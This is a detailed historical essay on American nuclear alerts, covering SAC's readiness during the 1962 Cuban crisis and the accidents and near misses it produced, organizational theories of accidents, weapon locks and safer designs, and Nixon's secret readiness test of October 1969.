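Norris elsewhere gives the peak as 2,962 weapons, and Smithsonian magazine dates the figure of 2,952 to 24 October. If Burr's figures for 24 October are right, SAC did nearly all the work of readying its bombers within two days of Kennedy's speech and added only 43 more bombers in the next eleven days. In that case, much of the loading must have taken place under DEFCON 3, which is plausible because Smithsonian describes ground crews racing to prepare every flyable bomber from the evening of the 22nd. Norris writes that SAC could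 launch 92.5 percent of its bombers and missiles within an hour at DEFCON 2.

SAC normally launched 12 armed B-52s a day on airborne alert. It raised this to 66, of which 28 flew a southern route toward the Mediterranean, 36 flew a northern route, and two monitored the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so they could report if an attack silenced it. By 5 November, SAC was launching 75 a day. Burr puts the number in the air at any moment at 65. This is consistent with the 47,168 hours flown between 22 October and 21 November, an average of about 67 aircraft in the air at a time.

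SAC also dispersed 183 B-47s, its older medium bombers, to 32 military and civilian airfields. The first left within two hours of the order, and all were in place within 24 hours. At Philadelphia International Airport, the crews of three radar-jamming B-47s stayed in a motel and ate in the terminal dining room wearing flight suits and pistols in shoulder holsters. A public address call for "Dr. Mordecai" to telephone his office would have been their signal to start their engines. Nuclear-armed B-47s spent most of the crisis at the airport in Columbus, Ohio. Dispersal also freed space at SAC's bases for bombers moving north, out of the way of the aircraft gathering to attack Cuba.

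The long-range missile force was still so new that SAC borrowed test missiles. SAC first used an agreement with the Air Force's development command on 24 October, and under it crews fitted warheads to nine missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base, a test site in California. The first two Minutemen in Montana went on alert on 27 October, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep the missiles working. The number of ready missiles changed with maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen, sometimes by the hour.

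The Navy normally kept three missile submarines on alert. During the crisis it raised the number to seven, carrying 112 missiles. Two of the submarines were under repair at Holy Loch in Scotland when the alert came, and their crews got both to sea within 24 hours.

The war plan shows how much this preparation could enlarge an attack. In the 1961 version, which the plan in force in October 1962 closely resembled, 15 minutes' warning allowed a strike by 1,004 bombers and missiles with 1,685 weapons. Fourteen hours or more of strategic warning raised that to 2,244 bombers and missiles with 3,267 weapons. The newer plan formally gave the president five options instead of one, but Norris considers that in practice all of them were massive strikes. The added preparation therefore did little to give Kennedy a smaller option.

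### Norstad's restraint in Europe

General Lauris Norstad commanded both American and NATO forces in Europe. On 22 October he ordered more intelligence collection, tighter security, more fully staffed command posts and equipment checks. United States Air Forces in Europe's *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962) also quotes his instruction to take no measures "which could be considered provocative" or which might disclose war plans. The next day he agreed to a "discreet" increase in readiness, which the air commander, General Landon, was to carry out gradually to avoid worsening tensions.

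Landon still took substantial measures. He brought 92 aircraft home from a weapons training center and moved fighters in ones and twos over 36 hours, in case of trouble on the air routes to West Berlin. He also transferred strike-plan targets from three squadrons in Germany to units in Britain, so the squadrons in Germany could fight a conventional battle over Berlin. All his tactical wings stopped training to catch up on maintenance, the kind of lull Grabo told analysts to watch for. But by 27 October he was letting aircraft above a set number go back to training.

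The readiness of nuclear weapons in Europe rose above its peacetime level. Norris counts 37 American aircraft in Europe and Turkey that were loaded with nuclear weapons on 25 October and ready to take off within 15 minutes. The White House note of 24 October lists all DEFCONs at 3. If that included Europe, Norstad's forces were at DEFCON 3 and he was holding back only on measures that the level allowed.

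Warsaw Pact observers seem to have noticed little that alarmed them. The Wilson Center's *Report to Czechoslovak Communist Party (CPCz) General Secretary Antonin Novotný* (1962), dated 28 October, says most NATO countries' troops were on combat alert but reports no increased activity by strategic air or rocket units in Europe. This single report from Prague cannot show what Moscow thought, but it suggests that Norstad largely succeeded in avoiding visible preparation for nuclear war in Europe, where a wider war seemed most likely to start.

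### Soviet readiness, and what Moscow could see

On 23 October, Soviet leaders ordered all troops to raise their battle readiness, canceled leave, and postponed discharges from the missile forces, air defense and submarine fleet. The next day, the defense minister and the head of the armed forces' political directorate reported to the party's Central Committee that the ministry was keeping the forces at the "highest state of military readiness" (Malinovskii and Epishev (1962), in *Report to CPSU Central Committee From Defense Minister Rodion Malinovskii*). The Warsaw Pact declared a joint alert, although Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, judges the alliance's role in the crisis negligible.

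The effect of these orders on Soviet nuclear weapons is much less clear. Norris could not establish whether the Soviet forces had a system like DEFCON, or how many bombers were loaded and ready. He estimates that 42 long-range missiles and about 160 bombers could reach the United States, with 300 to 320 weapons in all. Crews at the Baikonur launch site fueled two rockets reserved for space flights and fitted them with warheads. Rockets of that type took about twenty hours to prepare and could not stay on alert for more than a day, so the Soviet Union could not keep them ready for weeks the way SAC kept its bombers.

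On 22 October, no missile in Cuba had been fuelled, given a target or fitted with a warhead. According to the Soviet general in charge of the launchers, six to eight were operational when the order to dismantle them arrived on 28 October. That morning the CIA told the White House that all 24 were operational. American officials did not know that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. Norris reports that after Kennedy's speech Khrushchev withdrew his commander's authority to use those weapons, but historians dispute whether the commander ever had it.

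Soviet intelligence had plenty of chances to observe the American alert. Power's message was uncoded, and a Soviet trawler stationed off Holy Loch could report that the submarines and their supply ship had gone. General Gribkov, a Soviet participant, later said that Khrushchev and his advisers knew they were outnumbered by about 17 to 1 in strategic nuclear forces. Norris thinks that ratio is a little high.

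The surviving Soviet orders suggest that other things mattered more at first, such as Kennedy's "provocative announcement". Grechko cited it in *Soviet Marshal Andrei Grechko, Commander of the Warsaw Pact, telegram* (1962) when he asked the Hungarian defense minister to increase combat readiness. He sent the telegram on 23 October, before SAC went to DEFCON 2, so it cannot show how Moscow reacted to that move. On 21 November, as SAC was leaving DEFCON 2, Moscow publicly announced that its long-range missile troops were returning from full combat readiness to normal training. The Pentagon kept its own missile crews' "maximum" alert secret until 29 November, according to a press report reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Air Force Missile Crews Went on Maximum Alert During Cuban Crisis*.

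### Did the alert narrow Kennedy's choices?

Kennedy was under severe time pressure, most of it from Cuba. On 16 October American analysts said that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks. On 20 October they estimated that 16 launchers were already operational and could fire within eight hours of a decision. Plans for an attack on Cuba added further deadlines. That same day, Defense Secretary McNamara had four squadrons readied for a possible air strike before Kennedy had decided on one. He explained that if the president rejected the advisers' recommendation, "there won't be time to do it later."

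By 25 October McNamara was worried that the blockade would become a stalemate while construction continued, and he asked urgently for ways to tighten it. On the 27th the Joint Chiefs proposed air strikes followed by an invasion, but Kennedy showed little interest that day and kept working on a settlement. Norris describes plans to invade on the 28th if Khrushchev had not replied favorably.

The preparations for Cuba also weakened the forces in Europe that would have had to respond if Moscow had moved against Berlin. On 19 October Landon complained that an order to ship more than a million pounds of ammunition to the United States had reduced his command's readiness for war.

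SAC's bombers put less pressure on Kennedy. Keeping about 65 of them in the air, on flights of about 23 hours, took at least 66 takeoffs a day. One crew on the northern route refueled at least twice. If that was typical, tankers made more than 130 refuelings a day to keep fewer than one in twenty of the ready bombers in the air. SAC could not have kept much of its force flying this way, so most bombers had to depend on ground alert and dispersal. But SAC kept this small share in the air for a month, and Kennedy did not have to choose quickly between using the bombers and losing their readiness. He left SAC at DEFCON 2 for more than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, while he also pressed for the withdrawal of Soviet Il-28 bombers.

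The 15 American Jupiter missiles in Turkey were an obvious target for Soviet reprisal. They stood upright in the open, where a rifle bullet could disable one. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told Kennedy's advisers that if the United States bombed the missiles in Cuba, he expected Moscow to destroy those in Turkey. He said the NATO treaty would then require the United States to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union, and after that one could only hope that "cooler heads will prevail".

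On 22 October SAC handed the Jupiter squadron in Turkey over to Turkish crews, while Americans kept custody of the warheads. That day Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs send the custodians special orders not to let anyone fire a Jupiter without his specific authorization, even if the base was attacked, and to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried. Kennedy thus strengthened negative control of one weapon while the rest of the force was moving toward war readiness, which preserved a choice that Acheson's sequence would have removed.

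In April, Kennedy had forbidden crews to load nuclear bombs on F-100 fighters in Europe because the bombs had no electronic locks. Norris writes that the generals did persuade him to reverse this on 27 October. (Norris also thinks F-100s were probably among the 37 aircraft loaded on the 25th, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that lasted two more days.) The alert therefore put pressure on Kennedy to relax a safeguard he had chosen in calmer times, though it did not force him toward war.

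### Did it persuade Khrushchev?

LeMay and Power believed that visible readiness would stop Moscow from escalating. The Air Force still held that view fifty years later, when Air Force Global Strike Command (2012) credited SAC with helping to prevent escalation. The argument has some force. Soviet leaders knew how badly outnumbered they were, and they could see from the alert that the larger American force was ready for use within the hour. Moscow did not move against Berlin or Turkey, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

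Khrushchev knew the odds were against him before the alert. SAC had 1,422 weapons ready on 19 October, more than four times the whole Soviet force that could reach the United States, and the chiefs' advisers had already judged a Soviet decision for general war unlikely. Khrushchev also began to back away before DEFCON 2. Norris, relying on the historian Michael Dobbs, writes that on 23 October Khrushchev ordered some of his ships to turn around. On the morning of the 24th the White House staff still expected the Navy to intercept one of them, the *Kimovsk*, that afternoon, though it was probably more than 500 nautical miles away. The story that Soviet ships turned back at the last minute in the face of American resolve is wrong.

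As part of the settlement, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. These concessions to Khrushchev and the prospect of an invasion within days explain the settlement more fully than SAC's readiness does. The alert's risks are easier to document than its effect on the outcome. Thousands of armed flights and hastily prepared missiles created extra chances for accidents in the same weeks that a U-2 strayed into Soviet territory.

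Burr and Kimball suggest how both readings could be partly right. They think neither leader wanted war and that fear of accidents and miscalculation, a risk DEFCON 2 symbolized, pushed both to settle. Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October fits this, since he warned that neither of them could stop a war once it began. On this view, the alert helped because it was dangerous, and it put pressure on Kennedy as well as Khrushchev. It is still impossible to measure how much it helped, because Washington timed DEFCON 3 to the speech and DEFCON 2 to the blockade, so Khrushchev had to respond to each pair together.

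Norris adds that the immaturity of both sides' forces probably helped. Later, when the two arsenals were more equal and each side watched the other more closely, precautions that seemed prudent to each could have driven both toward war. The Soviet Union could not match SAC's increase in readiness in 1962, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that a full alert would be safe against an adversary that could.

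## Accidents and weakened control during nuclear alerts

The American alert of 1962 would have made an accident more likely even if Moscow had ignored it. Each step of force generation, from hauling weapons out of storage to taking off with them aboard, carries a small risk, and in 1962 crews repeated those steps for hundreds of bombers. The crews were often tired, and some of the equipment was untested.

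Alerts can also weaken negative control, which prevents unauthorized use. Most of its procedures take time, because a second person has to agree or a code has to arrive, so a commander ordered to be ready at once has a reason to shorten them. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025) argues that moving units quickly from peacetime routine to crisis deployment gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev serious command and control problems.

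In the main study of these problems, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the Cuban crisis for accidents and near misses. He found many, though the alert contributed more to some than to others.

### Untested missiles in Montana and California

Contractors had not finished testing the first ten Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when the crisis began. The missile wing accepted them anyway, according to wing historian Hallsell (2021) in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*. General Power told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. The maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. One weapons specialist remembered working 16-hour days, including weekends, for the next month.

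The missile's safeguards prevented a launch because they required commands from two separate underground control centers, and the wing had only one. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* explains that at another Minuteman site, two officers normally turned keys 12 feet apart, and the launch then needed a second "vote" from another center or an airborne command post. Andrus's men wired the critical part of a second launch unit into the one finished center so that a double crew could turn four keys there at the same time. Four people still had to act together, but they were now in one room, where one crew could more easily pressure or mislead the other.

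The Air Force had worried about accidental launches before the crisis. *Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) lists an August 1961 study of possible extra protection against an inadvertent Minuteman launch. In October 1962 SAC asked for an immediate technical evaluation of that danger at Malmstrom. The missiles passed, but crews still closed the heavy silo lids, disconnected the charges that would blow them open, and locked the lids by hand. Andrus later said that being 99 percent sure was "not good enough when you are looking at the possibility of starting WW III." A missile that ignited by accident would have exploded in its silo. If a launch order had come, maintenance crews would first have had to reconnect the charges and then drive away as fast as they could. SAC thus recovered some negative control by giving up some of the speed it had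 just gained.

SAC got little in return for the risk. Hallsell (2022) writes in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that nobody was entirely sure the new missile would work. A chronology of the wing, *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), describes the missiles' condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert". SAC already had more than 2,900 other weapons ready, so ten missiles that might not work could hardly have affected Moscow's calculations.

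The danger at Vandenberg in California came from a routine test flight of an Atlas missile, scheduled for that week. When the alert level rose to DEFCON 3, crews began putting nuclear warheads on missiles at the neighboring launch sites but left the test equipment on this one. They launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October without further orders from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account that political leaders did not know about the launch. Michael Krepon, who wrote the post, could only guess whether the base commander had failed to connect the test with the crisis or had wanted to send the Kremlin a message.

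The alert made this otherwise routine test launch dangerous. It had turned the test range into an armed missile base, so an observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. Krepon points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962. A government with such satellites might detect a similar launch within minutes and have to decide whether it was an attack.

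### Armed interceptors at unprepared airfields

Air-defense commanders expected Soviet missiles to hit their main bases first. On 22 October they ordered crews to load all available interceptors with their "primary armament", which for many aircraft meant nuclear rockets or missiles, and sent a third of the aircraft to smaller airfields. Within months, the command's own historians, McMullen, Volan and colleagues, described the result in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*. One chapter is about the 30th Air Division, which covered the upper Midwest.

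Bad weather had already closed Volk Field in Wisconsin, one of the division's main dispersal bases, and construction had made the runway at Des Moines unsafe for the heavier fighters. Some F-106s went instead to Hulman Field in Terre Haute, Indiana, where the runway was short and in poor condition and the crosswind was severe. One fighter's drag parachute failed on landing, and the aircraft ran into the barrier at the end of the runway but suffered only minor damage. It was carrying a nuclear rocket if its crew had followed the general loading order.

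Planners expected interceptors to stay at these airfields for a few hours, but the aircraft stayed for about a month. The parking area at Hulman was beside a main highway. Air policemen worked twelve-hour shifts, with airmen from other jobs filling the gaps. The nuclear rockets were supposed to stay within a certain temperature range, but crews had no adequate way to warm them on a parked aircraft, and the historians thought that winter weather would probably have jeopardized the operation. The rockets needed maintenance after two weeks, so daily "hazardous cargo" flights in November carried nuclear weapons back and forth over less populated areas. At Volk on 7 November, a safety officer found no radar for guiding landings in bad weather, no fire-fighting helicopter, and fewer bomb-disposal specialists than the rules required.

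The emergency plans of SAC and the air-defense command also conflicted. Both used several of the same airfields, and SAC's bombers landed there with little or no warning to the air-defense command. Eight B-47s arrived at Duluth, Minnesota, in the early hours of 23 October, and their crews did not know about the hazardous runways or the weight limits. The Air National Guard had to park its fighters on a closed runway to make room.

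A few nights later, a guard at Duluth's air-defense control center shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. McMullen and colleagues report that an alarm horn then sounded at Duluth and that the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron, unable to identify the signal, ordered its alert aircraft to take off. Controllers recalled them before they left the ground. Sagan places the scramble at Volk Field. In an interview for Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, he said that a wiring mistake there set off the horn for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm, and that the pilots started their engines "fully thinking an attack occurred". A commander telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the 11th Squadron was based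 at Duluth but had moved its dispersed F-106s to Volk on 23 October.

The danger was that interceptor pilots who believed war had begun would have been flying with nuclear weapons in the same skies as SAC's bombers, although they could not have attacked the Soviet Union from Wisconsin. A bear could have set off the fence alarm at any time, but outside a crisis the guards would have been less likely to suspect saboteurs, and the pilots less likely to believe that the horn meant war.

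The alert created a similar danger when a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory on 27 October. Sagan found that the American fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which crews had loaded under DEFCON 3. The pilots would have had little else to fire if they had met Soviet fighters.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

Airborne alert exposes armed aircraft to the ordinary hazards of flying. In March 1962, before the Cuban crisis, the 4245th Strategic Wing, a bomber unit in Texas, recorded three nuclear incidents. Its airborne-alert operation ended that month. The surviving summary does not give the causes of the incidents.

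On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares in southern Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. The airborne alert required refueling, a delicate maneuver, every day. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosives in two of them detonated on impact, scattering plutonium over the surrounding farmland. A third landed largely intact, and the Navy searched the Mediterranean for nearly three months before it recovered the fourth.

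Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 was keeping watch on the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, as SAC's bombers had in 1962. According to PS Audio's *Command and Control*, an essay on a hi-fi company's website, rubber cushions blocked a heating vent and caught fire. The crew could not put the fire out and bailed out after the aircraft lost power. One man died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice about seven miles west of the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and contaminated the ice with plutonium.

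Sagan noticed that this backup for the radar could have produced the signs of an attack. If the bomber had crashed into the base, or one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, SAC might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time.

Neither crash happened during a crisis. The bombs were in the air because SAC kept these flights going as a routine precaution. After Palomares, the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons over Spain. Later in 1966, SAC cut the airborne alert to a few bombers a day, partly because of the cost and partly because the growing missile force had made the flights less necessary. In 1968, after Thule, SAC stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne-alert flights, though bombers on ground alert kept their weapons aboard.

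### The klaxon at Kincheloe, 1973

On 25 October 1973, less than a day into the next worldwide alert, the alarm horns sounded in the bomber crews' building at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan. The crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the base command post called them back. According to Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973), workmen repairing or installing another horn at the base softball field had accidentally set off the alarm in the crews' building.

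Starting the engines was only an early step toward takeoff, and bomber crews could not attack without a separate order. Crews also responded to alarm horns in ordinary times, so the same mistake could have sent some of them to their aircraft on any day. During the alert, however, more bombers were armed and crews had more reason to think the alarm was real.

### Can organizations keep such accidents from happening?

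The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, that a dangerous technology with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. He called such accidents "normal" for that reason. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. The Duluth scramble fits this description because whoever installed the fence alarm had no reason to expect it to send pilots to their fighters, and the pilots had only minutes to find out what had happened.

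A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that seemed to avoid such accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that in these organizations leaders put safety first, backups covered for failed parts and tired people, and junior staff had the training and authority to stop an operation. The organizations also practiced constantly and learned from small mistakes. Other scholars expected that the same methods could make nuclear forces very safe.

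Backups are the clearest point of disagreement. If each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both safeguards, such as a shared wiring fault or a false belief that war has started, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. At Malmstrom, putting both launch crews in one room weakened this independence. A backup can also start an accident, as the sabotage alarm did.

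Sagan tested the two theories against the nuclear record because he expected it to favor the more optimistic one, since American nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added a political reason, which is that people who fear blame tend to hide or minimize near misses, so their organization learns less from them.

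The optimists have some good evidence, though. By June 1962 the 30th Air Division had completed 312 practice dispersal flights, and 99 percent of its combat aircrews had finished dispersal training. McMullen and colleagues wrote that the real dispersal went "surprisingly smoothly" and counted the Hulman landing as the only aircraft accident directly due to the emergency operations. Inspectors at the dispersal bases in November found nothing wrong with the handling of weapons. People caught the false alarms at Duluth and Kincheloe, and Duluth changed its horns afterward. La Porte and Rochlin also objected that they had never promised accident-free organizations, only described how some organizations achieve very low accident rates.

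The two theories address somewhat different questions, and both can be partly right, but Perrow's is the better guide to a large alert. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes day after day, so it can find and correct its mistakes. No one gets such practice at a worldwide nuclear alert, which the United States has ordered only a handful of times. The air-defense historians called the hurried transfer of fighter squadrons to Florida in 1962 "completely unrehearsed". It went reasonably well, but one success is little evidence of how the next attempt would go.

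### What the lack of a nuclear explosion proves

Nobody has set off a nuclear explosion by accident during an alert. Blair (2014), discussing a book by journalist Eric Schlosser, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None detonated at full force on American soil. Blair gives part of the credit to the engineers and handlers, even though they often lacked information they needed to make the weapons safer.

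The lack of a nuclear explosion in any of the 32 accidents is real evidence of safety, particularly where the explosives inside a bomb went off. It rules out a high risk per accident, but the risk could still have been troubling. If each accident had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none occurred. The accidents differed greatly, so this calculation only shows how much risk is compatible with such a record. Most of the accidents probably had little to do with an alert. The record of worldwide alerts is almost useless as statistical evidence, because even if each of the four alerts had carried a one in two risk of a nuclear accident, there would have been a one in sixteen chance of having none.

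The near misses don't settle the matter either. A safeguard held each time, but the last one was sometimes a man in a car flashing his lights. The number of independent safeguards that remained is a better test than whether one held. At Kincheloe there were several, because crews needed one order to take off and another to attack. If the interceptors had taken off from Wisconsin, only radio contact and the pilots' own judgment would have remained.

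### What locks and safer designs changed

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The lock, called a permissive action link, is a switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authority. It protects against theft, a rogue crew or an ally acting alone. Versions later spread to most American nuclear weapons, so negative control during an alert no longer depends only on guards, procedures and the loyalty of the people nearest the weapon.

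Locks work only if commanders use them as intended. A former Minuteman launch officer, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, says that SAC set its missile locks to all zeros so they could not delay a launch, and that crews in the 1970s had to check, as part of his launch checklist, that the zeros were still set. The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code. If the officer is right, SAC gave up negative control (preventing unauthorized launches) to protect positive control (ensuring that ordered launches happen), even in ordinary times.

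Locks against unauthorized use do not make a bomb safe in a fire. At the time of the Thule accident, according to PS Audio, weapon designers generally did not know whether their bombs would fail safely in a fire. Heat could melt solder, which might then flow and connect wires that were supposed to stay apart. From the late 1970s, engineers isolated the firing circuits behind "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a specific pattern of signals. They paired these with "weak links", parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links can give way. Many newer weapons also use a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off by impact or heat, which makes another accident like the one at Palomares less likely.

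Older designs stayed in service for years alongside newer ones. The Pentagon did not remove the SRAM-A air-launched missile from alert bombers until 1990, after weapon scientists warned about what might happen to it in a fire.

Even with these changes, force generation requires handlers to move weapons out of storage and commanders to take guards from other duties to protect convoys. A dispersed aircraft may land at an airfield whose staff have never serviced it. Tired people still misread signals, and locks inside warheads can't prevent an adversary from misreading a test launch. American bomber crews also have less practice with nuclear alert than their predecessors, because since 1991 they have experienced it almost entirely in exercises. A commander can reduce several of these risks by spreading the work over more days, but more of the force then stays exposed to the feared attack that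 prompted the alert.

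## Nixon's secret readiness test of October 1969

In October 1969 President Richard Nixon raised the readiness of American nuclear forces without any sign that the Soviet Union was about to attack. He wanted Soviet intelligence to notice. The operation, officially called the JCS Readiness Test, ran from 13 to 30 October. The public first learned of it in 1983 from a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh.

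### The threat behind the alert

Nixon wanted North Vietnam to make concessions at the Paris peace talks, and he thought Moscow could get them. He told President Charles de Gaulle of France that the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons, according to Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002). His way of applying pressure became known as the madman theory. A threat to use enormous force over a limited war is hard to believe from a leader who weighs the consequences, so the leader tries to look as if he might ignore them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official in 1972 that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy.

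*Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) traces the idea to President Eisenhower, whom Nixon had served as vice president. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, sent through the Indian prime minister, had helped end the Korean War in 1953. This was Nixon's favorite precedent, but it was weak, because State Department officials who looked for the warning in 1965 found no record of anything so specific.

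During 1969 Nixon tried several threats against North Vietnam. The Navy practiced laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade. In July Nixon sent word through a French intermediary that without progress by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force." Planners drafted a mining and bombing campaign, code-named Duck Hook, and one September paper listed nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railroad lines. In October Nixon called off the campaign, partly because of antiwar demonstrations due that month and in November, and ordered the alert instead. He kept the deadline but no longer planned to attack after it passed.

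### Visible in Moscow but not at home

Nixon raised the idea with Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird on the evening of 6 October. The Pentagon first replied with a summary of an air-defense exercise it had already approved, as Kissinger's military assistant, Alexander Haig, noted in *Memorandum From the Senior Military Assistant, National Security Council Staff (Haig)*. Haig then gave Laird's assistant, Colonel Robert Pursley, a list of requirements. The Soviets had to be able to see the measures and find them unusual but not threatening. The measures also had to be cheap and unlikely to reach the newspapers, and they could not disrupt essential missions or require agreement from allies.

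Pursley offered seven ideas on 8 October. He added that the costs and risks depended on the overall effect desired, "which is not known at this time." A Pentagon evaluation attached to another Haig memorandum compared how each measure would look to Soviet observers and to Americans:

- If submarines left port, Soviet spotters on shore would report it promptly, but the sailors' families would start to talk.
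- Extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border would stay out of the American press unless the Soviets shot one down.
- A halt to flying would save money, and the Soviets would probably notice it within a day.
- Radio silence would be easy to detect and "could be puzzling for long period," which the evaluators counted as an advantage.

They also warned that radio silence or a halt to flying could look like a sham without other changes, such as recalling personnel from leave or dispersing aircraft.

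Kissinger (1969), in *Military Alerts*, recommended five of the seven proposed actions to Nixon, leaving out the reconnaissance flights and the submarines. Nixon approved them on 9 October. Laird's plan of 11 October, the Defense Department's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), required commands to reach the highest readiness they could "consistent with no change in DEFCON." Burr and Kimball say the plan left the DEFCON unchanged to avoid complications. A worldwide DEFCON 3 would also have been hard to keep out of the news, as the 1960 alert had shown. Because the DEFCON did not change, the usual list of four worldwide DEFCON alerts omits this operation, in which SAC flew armed bombers.

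### The measures, 13 to 30 October

The plan had SAC start two days before the other commands, so that Soviet observers would see readiness grow. Forces would maintain the heightened readiness until American intelligence showed that Moscow had noticed. In mid-October General Earle Wheeler proposed a second phase to strengthen the signals in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, and the White House approved it on October 17. The dates below come from the orders, Burr and Kimball, and the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969).

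| October | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | SAC stops training flights and begins putting more bombers on ground alert | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 15 (planned) | Other commands stop training flights, and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean restricts its radio and radar | Defense Department |
| 16 | A naval task force begins operating in the Sea of Japan | CIA |
| 17 | The Joint Chiefs tell the Pacific command to keep as many missile submarines at sea as possible | Burr and Kimball |
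| 18 | SAC resumes flying | Burr and Kimball |
| 20 | The destroyer *Orleck* shadows a Soviet merchant ship bound for North Vietnam | Burr and Kimball |
| 25 | SAC stops training flights again | Burr and Kimball |
| 27–30 | B-52s fly airborne alert with nuclear weapons aboard | Burr and Kimball |
| 30 | Forces return to normal in the early morning | Burr and Kimball |

(SAC's own history dates its first stand-down to 12 October, but the order says 8 a.m. on the 13th.)

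Additional measures for Europe, listed in a document posted by the National Security Archive, included having troops occupy border observation posts and increase surveillance along the West German frontier. SAC's long-range missiles, always on high alert, took no part because the bombers offered an easier show of force.

The armed flights, code-named Giant Lance, were the most serious step. B-52s of the 92nd Strategic Aerospace Wing circled over eastern Alaska on one of several routes SAC had drawn up for a crisis. SAC had stopped carrying nuclear weapons on such flights after the Thule crash 21 months earlier. Ground crews put other selected bombers into "maintenance generation", meaning the aircraft had nuclear weapons aboard and were ready to fly but had no flight crews waiting in them.

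### What the commanders knew

The commanders who carried out the test did not know its purpose. In his first messages, Wheeler told them that "higher authority" wanted to test their ability to respond to a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. According to Burr and Kimball, no one had a confrontation in mind, and the word "confrontation" soon disappeared from the messages. SAC officers guessed, probably correctly, that the test had to do with the Vietnam negotiations and a speech that Nixon had scheduled for 3 November.

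Wheeler knew a little more, because a liaison officer had told him on 9 October that Kissinger wanted to convince the Soviets that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality around 1 November. But Wheeler did not know what Moscow was supposed to do in response. He wrote to Laird on 6 November that success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown", and suggested that next time at least the two of them and the senior commanders should know the goals.

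### Vietnam or China?

Burr and Kimball, like Sagan and Suri, explain the alert as pressure over Vietnam. Their best evidence is a 17 October diary entry by H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff. Haldeman wrote that Kissinger had told him of "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. The timing also fits this explanation. In late September Nixon had arranged to telephone Kissinger during a meeting with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, so that Kissinger could pass on a warning that the train had left the station. Haig wanted the measures finished long enough before 3 November for Nixon to find out whether the signals had worked.

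The other explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. The Soviet Union and China had clashed on their border in March 1969, and the National Security Archive has published a record in which a KGB officer asks how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) reproduces an American military judgment that the Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years, possibly to prepare for such an attack. Kissinger does not mention the alert directly in his memoirs, but he writes that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese facilities.

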